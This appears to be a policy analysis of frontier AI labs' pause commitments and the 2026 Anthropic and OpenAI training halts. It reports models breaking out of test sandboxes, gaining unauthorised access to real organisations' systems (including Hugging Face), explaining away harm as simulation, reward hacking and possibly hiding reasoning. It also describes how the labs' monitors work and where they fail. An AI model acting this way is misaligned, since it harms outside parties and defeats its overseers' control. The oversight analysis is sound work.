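In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels and placed Anthropic's own models at level 2 (Anthropic 2023). The levels were loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow for dangerous germs. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards for the next level weren't ready. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

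To stop in time, Anthropic needed an early warning. It would test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it, a measure that also counts better training methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the tests so that a model would trigger them at a sixth of the computing power that would make it dangerous. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units, it should trigger the tests at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic would test the model at 99 units, find nothing, and test again at 396, well past the trigger point but still about a third short of the danger.

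The calculation works only if someone knows roughly where the danger begins. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin because the science of testing couldn't support a precise figure, according to the changelog in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would stop training if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, and would do the analysis afterwards. The FAA had taken the same approach with the DC-10, grounding it because it might not meet the standards. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. Its partners would keep their access to existing models during the pause, so Anthropic would still have some income.

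OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would keep developing it only if that risk was high or lower. The framework described pausing as the "last resort", though potentially a necessary one. OpenAI also planned safety drills at least once a year so that staff could practise responding to an emergency.

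| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model sets off a warning test before the next level's safeguards are ready | A model reaches "critical" risk, or OpenAI forecasts that it will |
| What stops | Training and release of that model | Work that makes that model more capable |
| What carries on | Partners' use of existing models | Work that makes the model safer |
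| Who decides | The policy prescribes the pause, and the board must approve any change to the policy | The chief executive or a deputy, whom the board can overrule |
| What ends the stop | Anthropic puts the safeguards in place, or shows that the test was too cautious and replaces it | Safeguards bring the risk down to "high" or lower |

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed voluntary commitments. Each promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. A stop would last until the company considered its safeguards adequate.

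Google DeepMind's framework, from the same month, was more flexible. If a model approached a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready, DeepMind would put development or release on hold, or take other precautions. Meta made a firmer commitment in its framework of February 2025. It would stop developing a model if it found a critical risk that it couldn't reduce, and would withhold a model with a high risk until safeguards had lowered the risk. Both companies left the decision to stop or restart to their own managers.

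### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required staff to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level, the category for the most dangerous models, until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not yet written the standards for those safeguards, but expected to do so before any model reached that level. Read literally, that is a weak condition for resuming development, because a company can specify a safeguard without building it. Elsewhere, however, the framework required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk while development continued.

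A new clause in the same document allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm what the rival had done and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

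If criminals can already get a dangerous model from a careless company, OpenAI's safeguards protect the public less than they otherwise would. An airline had a similar reason in 1979 not to ground its DC-10s while others kept flying theirs.

The conditions are weaker than they look. A company can easily stay more protective than a rival that has hardly any safeguards. The condition about overall risk is more demanding, but several companies could each conclude that relaxing their own safeguards would add little to the existing risk, and the total could still rise considerably.

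OpenAI also gave safety drills lower priority, in favour of continually testing its safeguards with simulated attacks. Those attacks can show whether a safeguard works, but they give managers less practice in halting a training run than drills do. A drill would have been an easy way to find out whether the company could carry out a pause.

### Anthropic withdraws the unconditional pause

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund call this the policy's most significant update so far in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

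The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now mostly in the second group, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic still promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only in circumstances that depend on whether it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress into one year.

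| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Does version 3.0 require a delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Yes, until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, have contained the risk | Yes, until Anthropic's own precautions are at least as good |
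| At least one of them has weak safeguards | No |
| Too little to tell | No fixed rule, and Anthropic will use its judgement |

The last two rows probably describe the usual situation, since one careless rival is enough to cancel the duty to delay and labs keep much of their work secret. The burden of proof has also shifted since 2023, when a warning sign was enough to stop training while staff investigated. As of 2026, Anthropic's policy obliges it to stop only if it has strong evidence about other companies.

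Anthropic did add a check for decisions that rely heavily on comparisons with rivals. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether to go ahead. If a major part of their case is that the company adds little to the risk others already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, must also approve the decision. But the new list of governance commitments contains nothing like the earlier promise to keep enough money in reserve for a pause.

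In April, Anthropic revised the policy again, adding that it might also pause in other situations. In its changelog, Anthropic describes the April changes as mostly clarifications. By July, the policy stated that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on every developer. It says that if a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic had argued against similar reasoning, warning of a "race to the bottom" and saying that other companies' dangerous models wouldn't make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

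In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also doubted that one company could meet the strictest standards. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model from top-priority attacks by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A promise to pause until Anthropic reached that level of protection could have meant pausing indefinitely. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

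Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes a widespread expectation that Anthropic will make some effort on safety but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. Some critics went further and dismissed all such commitments by labs as worthless. Mowshowitz also describes the worry that other developers will follow Anthropic's example: "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

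In Anthropic's defence, it had always reserved the right to amend the policy with its board's approval. In the 2023 text, it even envisaged loosening the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition is a much weaker reason. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful companies overtook it, had "not yet arisen". So it removed the rule before the rule became hard to follow, without having trained a model in violation of it. Critics object to this because a promise about a future emergency is worth much less if a company can withdraw it as the emergency approaches.

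### Why a lab struggles to bind itself

A lab with a safety framework writes the test, runs it, judges the result and can change the rules. McDonnell Douglas could do none of these things when its DC-10 was grounded.

The test is hard to write, even for people who want it to be strict. Anthropic rewrote its definition of a "highly capable" model in April 2026 and again in July. By then the definition covered a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, as well as a doubling in the pace of AI progress that was plausibly due to automated research. If computing power and training methods together normally make models nine times better in a year by one measure, doubling the pace would make them 9 × 9 = 81 times better in a year. AI tools that merely kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed would not cross the threshold.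 Anthropic's reason was that steady progress may well continue without speeding up. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI's rules have similar gaps. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for cyberattacks vague and says it is "very unclear" how much assurance is enough for safeguards against misuse.

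The results can be just as hard to judge. Once Anthropic's models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the outcome was still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

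Anthropic was cautious in May 2025, when it turned on its level 3 safeguards without being certain that it needed them. But those safeguards existed, and the company could run them at a reasonable cost. Leaving a training run idle because of an ambiguous test is a much bigger step, and the people who have to decide are also responsible for the company's revenue.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders appoint its members and can act without it. The framework says the group can't "filibuster". The board can reverse the leaders' decisions, but that means disagreeing with the people who know most about the model.

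According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which runs the tests, in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team remained. The 2023 framework had given that team the job of measuring risks and forecasting new ones. An outsider would need to know who was doing that work before trusting a statement that no threshold had been crossed.

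On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. It switched on the level 3 safeguards the same month. Anthropic said the threat it had in mind was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through theft. That may be right, but a company that can change a standard in the month it has to meet it can do that instead of pausing.

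### Whether a looser promise could bind more

The looser policies may change more of what a company does, because everyone expects to follow them. A rule that would make a company fall behind the leaders may never take effect, since managers could repeal it, persuade themselves that the trigger hasn't been met, or make the required safeguards trivial. Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safety levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy.

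Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. Its level 3 rules were demanding but feasible, and it says they pushed staff to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.0, Anthropic tries to keep up that pressure by publishing goals that it will grade itself against, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report if the models are highly capable and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version.

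Hardly anything would count as breaking a promise this flexible. Under the old policy, an employee could point to a failed test and ask why training was continuing, but under the new one they might have to show that Anthropic hadn't *strongly considered* a pause. Reports and grades make it easier for outsiders to criticise a decision, but they don't stop a training run.

The halts of 2026 don't settle the argument. Anthropic stopped work after loosening its policy, so it evidently could stop without a rigid promise. OpenAI paused some training in August when it judged that its model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The written threshold seems to have mattered in that case, although OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework that contained it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

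### What the law adds

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promised in its framework to pause training under certain conditions, and kept training after those conditions were met, it would be breaking the law. But SB 53 doesn't require a pause, and it lets developers choose what to promise.

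Labs can also put their most ambitious promises in a different document from the one they write for legal compliance. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI (2026) published its own legal compliance framework in May, alongside the older Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, though the two documents define the highest level for cyberattacks in almost the same way. Only the Preparedness Framework explicitly requires OpenAI to halt development. Under the legal framework, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and it may approve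 continued development if the risk is acceptable. This implies that development would otherwise stop, but a regulator would have an easier case if the document stated it explicitly.

OpenAI can also amend the legal framework. It commits to publishing any material change and its reasons within 30 days of making it, so it could loosen a promise up to a month before explaining why.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a pause. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must reduce them before proceeding. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act requires every provider of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks, and the European Commission can fine those that don't. The company still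 proposes the criteria for acceptable risk and is the first to judge whether its model meets them.

Both sets of rules make it riskier for a lab to secretly ignore its own framework, but neither works like the FAA's order grounding the DC-10. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for something closer to that order, a government power to block the release of dangerous models.

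### OpenAI's code red

In December 2025 OpenAI quickly put work aside in response to competition. Google had released a strong new model the month before, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. OpenAI postponed other products, including advertising and AI agents for shopping and health, so that staff could focus on improving ChatGPT.

Nobody had to establish that the company had crossed a threshold. A rival's better product shows up in rankings and user numbers within days, while Anthropic was still unsure about biological risks after a long laboratory trial. Altman also had the authority to reassign staff, and delaying the other products was in the company's commercial interest.

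OpenAI's code red was meant to improve ChatGPT faster and didn't halt training, so it wasn't a safety stand-down. But managers had to take engineers off products already planned, much as they would in a feature freeze. OpenAI could do that within days when it was worried about losing customers.

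## Anthropic's halt to feature work and training, April to August 2026

In early April 2026, four months after OpenAI's code red, Anthropic also took engineers off planned products, in its case to improve security. Its security team began directing a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary, and product teams stopped developing most new features. That summer, after its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests, Anthropic halted its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It described both halts in a post on 31 August, by which time most of the work had resumed.

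### The feature freeze

Anthropic had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough that well-resourced attackers might try to steal it. Staff were also running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, on a scale the usual access controls and monitoring weren't built for. Anthropic calls the halt proactive and names no breach that prompted it, whereas Microsoft stopped work on Windows after a year of worm attacks.

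About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left pretraining and RL to work on safeguards and security. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to its models' parameters or to customer data. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and made internal services verify one another's identity before communicating. These security changes should outlast the freeze, because a cluster that blocks traffic by default will keep blocking it after the engineers return to product work. But Anthropic gave no figures for them, such as how many accounts lost access, so it is hard to judge how much safer the company became.

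Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its earlier work. Most had met them by early summer, two or three months after the halt began. Anthropic's post doesn't include the criteria, the number of teams, or what happened to the teams that had not yet met them. If those teams stayed on security work, the criteria were enforced, but they may have returned to their earlier work anyway.

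Separate criteria for each team are, on paper, an improvement on Microsoft's 2002 push, which managers ended largely on their own judgement. But Microsoft's push was much broader, since everyone who worked on Windows stopped on the same day, while Anthropic moved only some of its people.

The freeze delayed another security project. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals with deadlines, included a goal to explore what the company's key work would look like under extreme security, including networks cut off from the outside world. On 5 May Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that the people involved could help with general hardening, which it expected to bring greater safety benefits. The entry was written during the freeze, so it is some evidence, beyond the later post, that Anthropic really was moving people. It also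 shows that the hardening would continue after the teams returned to their usual work. Anthropic didn't expect to complete it within a few months, and by October the target date was July 2027.

### How much of the company stopped

Anthropic didn't say what share of its staff the 150 engineers were. They would be 5% of a company of 3,000 people and 3% of one of 5,000. If they all stayed for three months, they supplied 450 person-months of work. Microsoft's push took about 17,000 person-months, if 8,500 people stopped their usual work for two months. The 150 don't include the researchers who moved, or product staff who had to put features aside without joining the security effort, so the share of staff affected was larger.

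Much of Anthropic's main business continued. It released Claude Fable 5 in June, around when most teams were meeting their exit criteria. On 14 August, two weeks after it first reported the summer's incidents, it disclosed that it had developed a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Some researchers temporarily left pretraining, but Anthropic reported no halt to pretraining itself. In November it announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

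Anthropic could still release a major model during its feature freeze, so its halt was less complete than an airline's grounding of an aircraft. It also had less reason to fear that customers would leave, because it sells access to its models and could offer a better one while giving up new features for a few months.

### A month without changes to RL environments

Anthropic carried out a second freeze in April, in its training programme. RL takes place in "environments", each combining tasks with a way of scoring them. If the scoring is careless, the model can collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

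Anthropic had caught an example in February, while training Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff discarded three days of training, returned to a copy of the model saved before the behavior appeared, and changed the training environments. An AI lab has an advantage over an aircraft manufacturer because, if it notices a fault early, it can undo the work and lose only a few days.

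By spring, teams were producing new environments faster than anyone could check them. Staff also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Such training may teach a model to hide its real reasoning, which would make the model much harder to supervise.

Anthropic therefore froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software while the people who had made the environments tested and repaired them. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, citing problems that ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks. A faulty environment could return only after it was fixed and passed a new certification.

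This freeze is better documented publicly than the feature freeze, because Anthropic reported roughly how many hazards it found and what had to happen to each one. The checks still depended on people, and Anthropic admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed the automatic warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training for longer than they should have. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon made a similar mistake when they explained away the pressure in the drill pipe.

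Anthropic also tested whether these flaws matter. It deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the trained model tampered with its own reward and attacked systems it had no permission to access. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of the models Anthropic sells.

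The comparison is good because the extra training was the main difference between the two versions. It probably exaggerates the danger in ordinary training, though, because all 80 environments were open to cheating, while Anthropic had flagged a little over a tenth of its normal mix. The experiment is a reasonable argument for removing bad environments, but it can't show how much harm the April freeze prevented.

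### What the spring work missed

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. Two days later Anthropic began searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during exercises that an outside partner had built. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

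In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the search had overlooked. Staff then scanned 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. They found nothing else as serious. An outside check would be particularly valuable because one Claude model was looking for misbehaviour by other Claude models.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, found a separate case. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a cybersecurity test. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, they ended every run within an hour of the alert and cut off internal access to the most capable models. The institute later found that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43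 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The institute found no resulting real-world harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, so the results are weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. Its response was close to a factory line stop, in that the people running the test could end it themselves. They did, but the actions had begun three days earlier.

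Anthropic acknowledges that its spring security work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, the month the freeze began, as Congressman Greg Casar (2026) noted in a letter to the company. Anthropic says that its internal security didn't contribute, since the models hadn't broken out of its own systems. That may be correct, but it also means that 150 extra engineers were securing Anthropic's systems while the models were getting out through a partner's. Anthropic was able to carry out the feature freeze, which may well have made the company harder to attack. But the freeze didn't lead anyone to this hazard, which Anthropic began looking for only after a rival had reported a similar one.

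### The summer training pause

After the incidents, Anthropic stopped outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the higher-risk RL environments for those models for several weeks. The company told Axios that it needed the time to introduce live monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the sealed computing environments in which models are supposed to work (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

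For evaluations, staff built an automatic monitor that looks for a model trying to escape or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests into stronger sandboxes. Before their tests could resume, partners had to agree to new practices, including no internet access by default and clear instructions on what the model may and may not touch.

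RL needed a modified monitor, because a model that loses reward whenever the monitor catches it misbehaving may learn to avoid being caught instead of learning to behave. Anthropic tried to design the new version without that incentive. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed an updated monitor.

| | Feature freeze | Freeze on environment changes | Training pause |
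|---|---|---|---|
| When | Early April to early summer, for most teams | About a month from April | Several weeks in the summer |
| Trigger | The security team's view that exposure was outgrowing defences | Flaws piling up faster than staff could fix them | The incidents in cybersecurity tests |
| What stopped | Most new features and some research | Changes to production RL environments | Higher-risk RL on unreleased models |
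| What allowed a restart | Unpublished criteria for each team | Repair and certification of faulty environments | A working monitor or, for some environments, a manual review |
| Who bore the burden | Customers waiting for features, and a postponed security project | The teams that build environments | Teams developing unreleased models, and outside testers |

Stop authority is the least clear of the five. The security team directed the April effort and could take people away from research, which is more power than Ed Pierson had at Boeing. But Anthropic doesn't say who approved the effort, who could have refused, or who ordered the summer pause.

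Its account of the halts also mentions no threshold from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Axios points out that Anthropic had previously seen no immediate need to pause because of its models' growing capabilities, as long as it followed its safety rules. Managers evidently decided to stop for reasons those rules didn't cover.

The training pause had the best exit criteria of the three, because each risky environment stayed shut until a particular safeguard was ready. Like the criteria for the DC-10, they required a repair before the restart and a check that would continue afterwards. They didn't require Anthropic to find out why its models had behaved as they did, and it was still investigating when most training restarted.

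### How newer models behaved

On 9 September, Anthropic published its assessment of the first incidents. In July it had suggested that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It now concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their statements. Audits before release had not revealed how severe the problem was.

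Anthropic then recreated elements of the incidents in simulation. In one of these tests, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The drop is large, but the halts may have had little to do with it. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. It suspects the improvement came from newer RL environments and more training aimed at good behaviour, and adding more of that training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. Staff may have developed some of this during the halts, but they could also have done so without them. Mythos 5 was also an outlier and the worst of the models, so the next two would probably have shown some improvement anyway through regression to the mean.

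Another weakness of simulated tests is that models can recognise them. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, and a model that behaves well may also have recognised a test. Anthropic and the British institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' behaviour, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

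The remaining 30% should still count, even if the models knew they were only being tested. In the institute's own study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often went ahead with actions that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They also found similar results in other companies' models, which a halt at Anthropic could not correct.

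Tests of the monitors are more relevant to the summer pause, since installing them was one of its main purposes. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Another new type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The live monitors are therefore an improvement, at least against the kinds of failure Anthropic already knows about.

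### Steven Adler's objection

OpenAI also paused some training in August. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the labs' changes of pace a good first step. But he wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable across the leading companies, "not just ad hoc decisions", and thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

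The complaint about controls seems too harsh, because Anthropic had by then installed monitors that block an action before it happens. The other complaint is harder to answer, because Anthropic chose the trigger, scope and exit criteria for all three halts and judged for itself whether it had met the criteria. Its post sets no rule for when it would halt training again, so neither its staff nor its rivals can predict the next halt.

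Casar similarly objected that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate its assurances while it withheld the logs. Most reinforcement learning had already restarted when the letter also asked whether Anthropic would hold comparable training runs until METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had finished an independent review.

Anthropic has answered part of this. A week after Casar's letter, it published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident and announced an agreement that gives METR wide access to records and lets employees share confidential information. The review will run for at least eight weeks and covers the incidents, but not whether each team met its exit criteria in the spring.

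Anthropic agrees with much of the criticism about predictability. It wants the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible, to replace private decisions like the one it had just made. In October it promised a policy proposal on embedded evaluators by 15 December. It gave itself until 15 January 2027 to publish proposals on the pace of AI development or explain why it had decided against them.

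## OpenAI's training pauses, July to October 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its own training twice after its July disclosure, which had prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer, then halted training again in September and resumed it on 1 October. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the summer halt was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

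A break-in in July led to the pauses. OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skill left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The danger came from how OpenAI was running models internally. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so delaying a release would have made no difference.

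### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The dates in OpenAI's technical report show how close staff came to stopping the tests for good.

| Date | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders still didn't grasp the significance on 5 July |
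| 27 June | Suspicious activity on the research network, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal software service, which had crashed | Staff rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of the service's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the test, and blocked it completely the next day |

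By 8 July the agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The leaders handling the 5 July incident evidently had some power to stop things, because OpenAI took the damaged service offline that day, but they didn't know enough to keep the tests stopped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they were unaware of the message board and of what the agents' communication meant. Yet one team had seen an agent using the board in late May, and the responders on 27 June had also identified it. It isn't clear whether those employees lacked the authority to order a stop or saw no need for one. A test of hacking skill is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so employees who traced an alert to the test may have thought they had solved the problem.

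The interruption in early July was in effect a small stand-down with a poor exit criterion. Staff repaired the service and restarted the tests, much as the mechanic in Ohno's example might replace a fuse without asking why it blew. Asking why the agents tried to reach the internet would have led staff to a deeper cause. Agents that couldn't solve a task were looking for the answer elsewhere. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in. Rebuilding the service closed one route to the internet, but agents still had the same reason to look for another.

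People with the authority to stop a training run rely on warnings reaching them. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. In its August technical report, the company still listed these decision rights among the things it would clarify.

### What stopped in the summer

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers in any job that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) warned that its new controls would come "at the cost of research velocity" and said it was briefing its board's safety committee. Neither that disclosure nor the August post about the training pause names the person who ordered the halt.

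Finding all the work that had to stop took time, even though teams across the company worked on it. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the prototype's family of models. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it, and on 29 July staff shut down another version in the family that they had missed. A lab must first work out where each version of a model is running, whereas the FAA could ground every American DC-10 with a single order and anyone at an airport could see the parked aircraft. In August OpenAI was still developing tools that would let responders halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or task.

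The two-week pause in RL covered the latest models OpenAI planned to release. During the pause, staff hardened the training environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended monitoring. OpenAI also moved people from other work to security, safety and alignment (getting models to behave as intended).

OpenAI had good reason to stop RL as well as the tests. When it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the prototype, it found that complex cheating had become more common as the run went on, and that training had then reinforced it. If OpenAI had changed only the tests, it could have trained the same habits into its next model.

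OpenAI restarted its work in stages. It restored a limited, more secure way of running code fairly quickly, then examined each workload, such as a training run or a test, to decide whether it could resume. Some workloads needed only the new controls, while others needed further changes. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work when moving workloads to the new environments. The largest planned RL run was still on hold on 26 August, while OpenAI used smaller runs to check its safeguards and its models' behaviour. This order is sensible because a small run can expose a faulty safeguard before a more capable model can exploit it.

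These separate checks are stricter than Microsoft's exit criteria in 2002, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell when the halt ended. OpenAI also didn't publish the dates of the two-week pause or the standard for ending it. The pause was over by the time the company described it on 18 August, although ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that OpenAI "would pause" some training. A hint had come earlier that month, when OpenAI staff said at a security conference that the company was slowing down testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

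### What carried on, and who paid

According to Forlini, work on customer products, other research and smaller training runs continued throughout. OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep its products running, but also a technical one. The models in the July test lacked many of the protections used in products. OpenAI later found that giving a model ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its tendency to attack the infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. This supports leaving ChatGPT running, though the figure comes from OpenAI's own test and a hundredfold reduction still leaves some risk.

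The burden therefore fell mostly on research. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Their estimate is well below Microsoft's $100 million figure for its 2002 push, but it excludes the engineers' time, any idle chips and the value of the delayed research. No agreement required OpenAI's rivals to pause too. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

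### Monitoring at a fifth of the computing cost

Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its RL runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the incident happened. It now requires monitoring whenever a model uses tools during RL or testing, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the less advanced of the two models in the break-in. For Astra, the rule covers all tool use.

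The monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or piece of a word). When something looks suspicious, they pass it to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI can therefore limit the checks that need the most computing power to a small part of the activity.

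Even so, monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers. (Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to updating it.) Suppose an RL run spends 60% of its computing power on having the model attempt tasks and 40% on learning from the results. Monitoring the attempts would add 0.2 × 60%, or 12%, to the computing power the run needs. A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year, so the monitoring that OpenAI introduced around it may well take up more training capacity than the pause itself.

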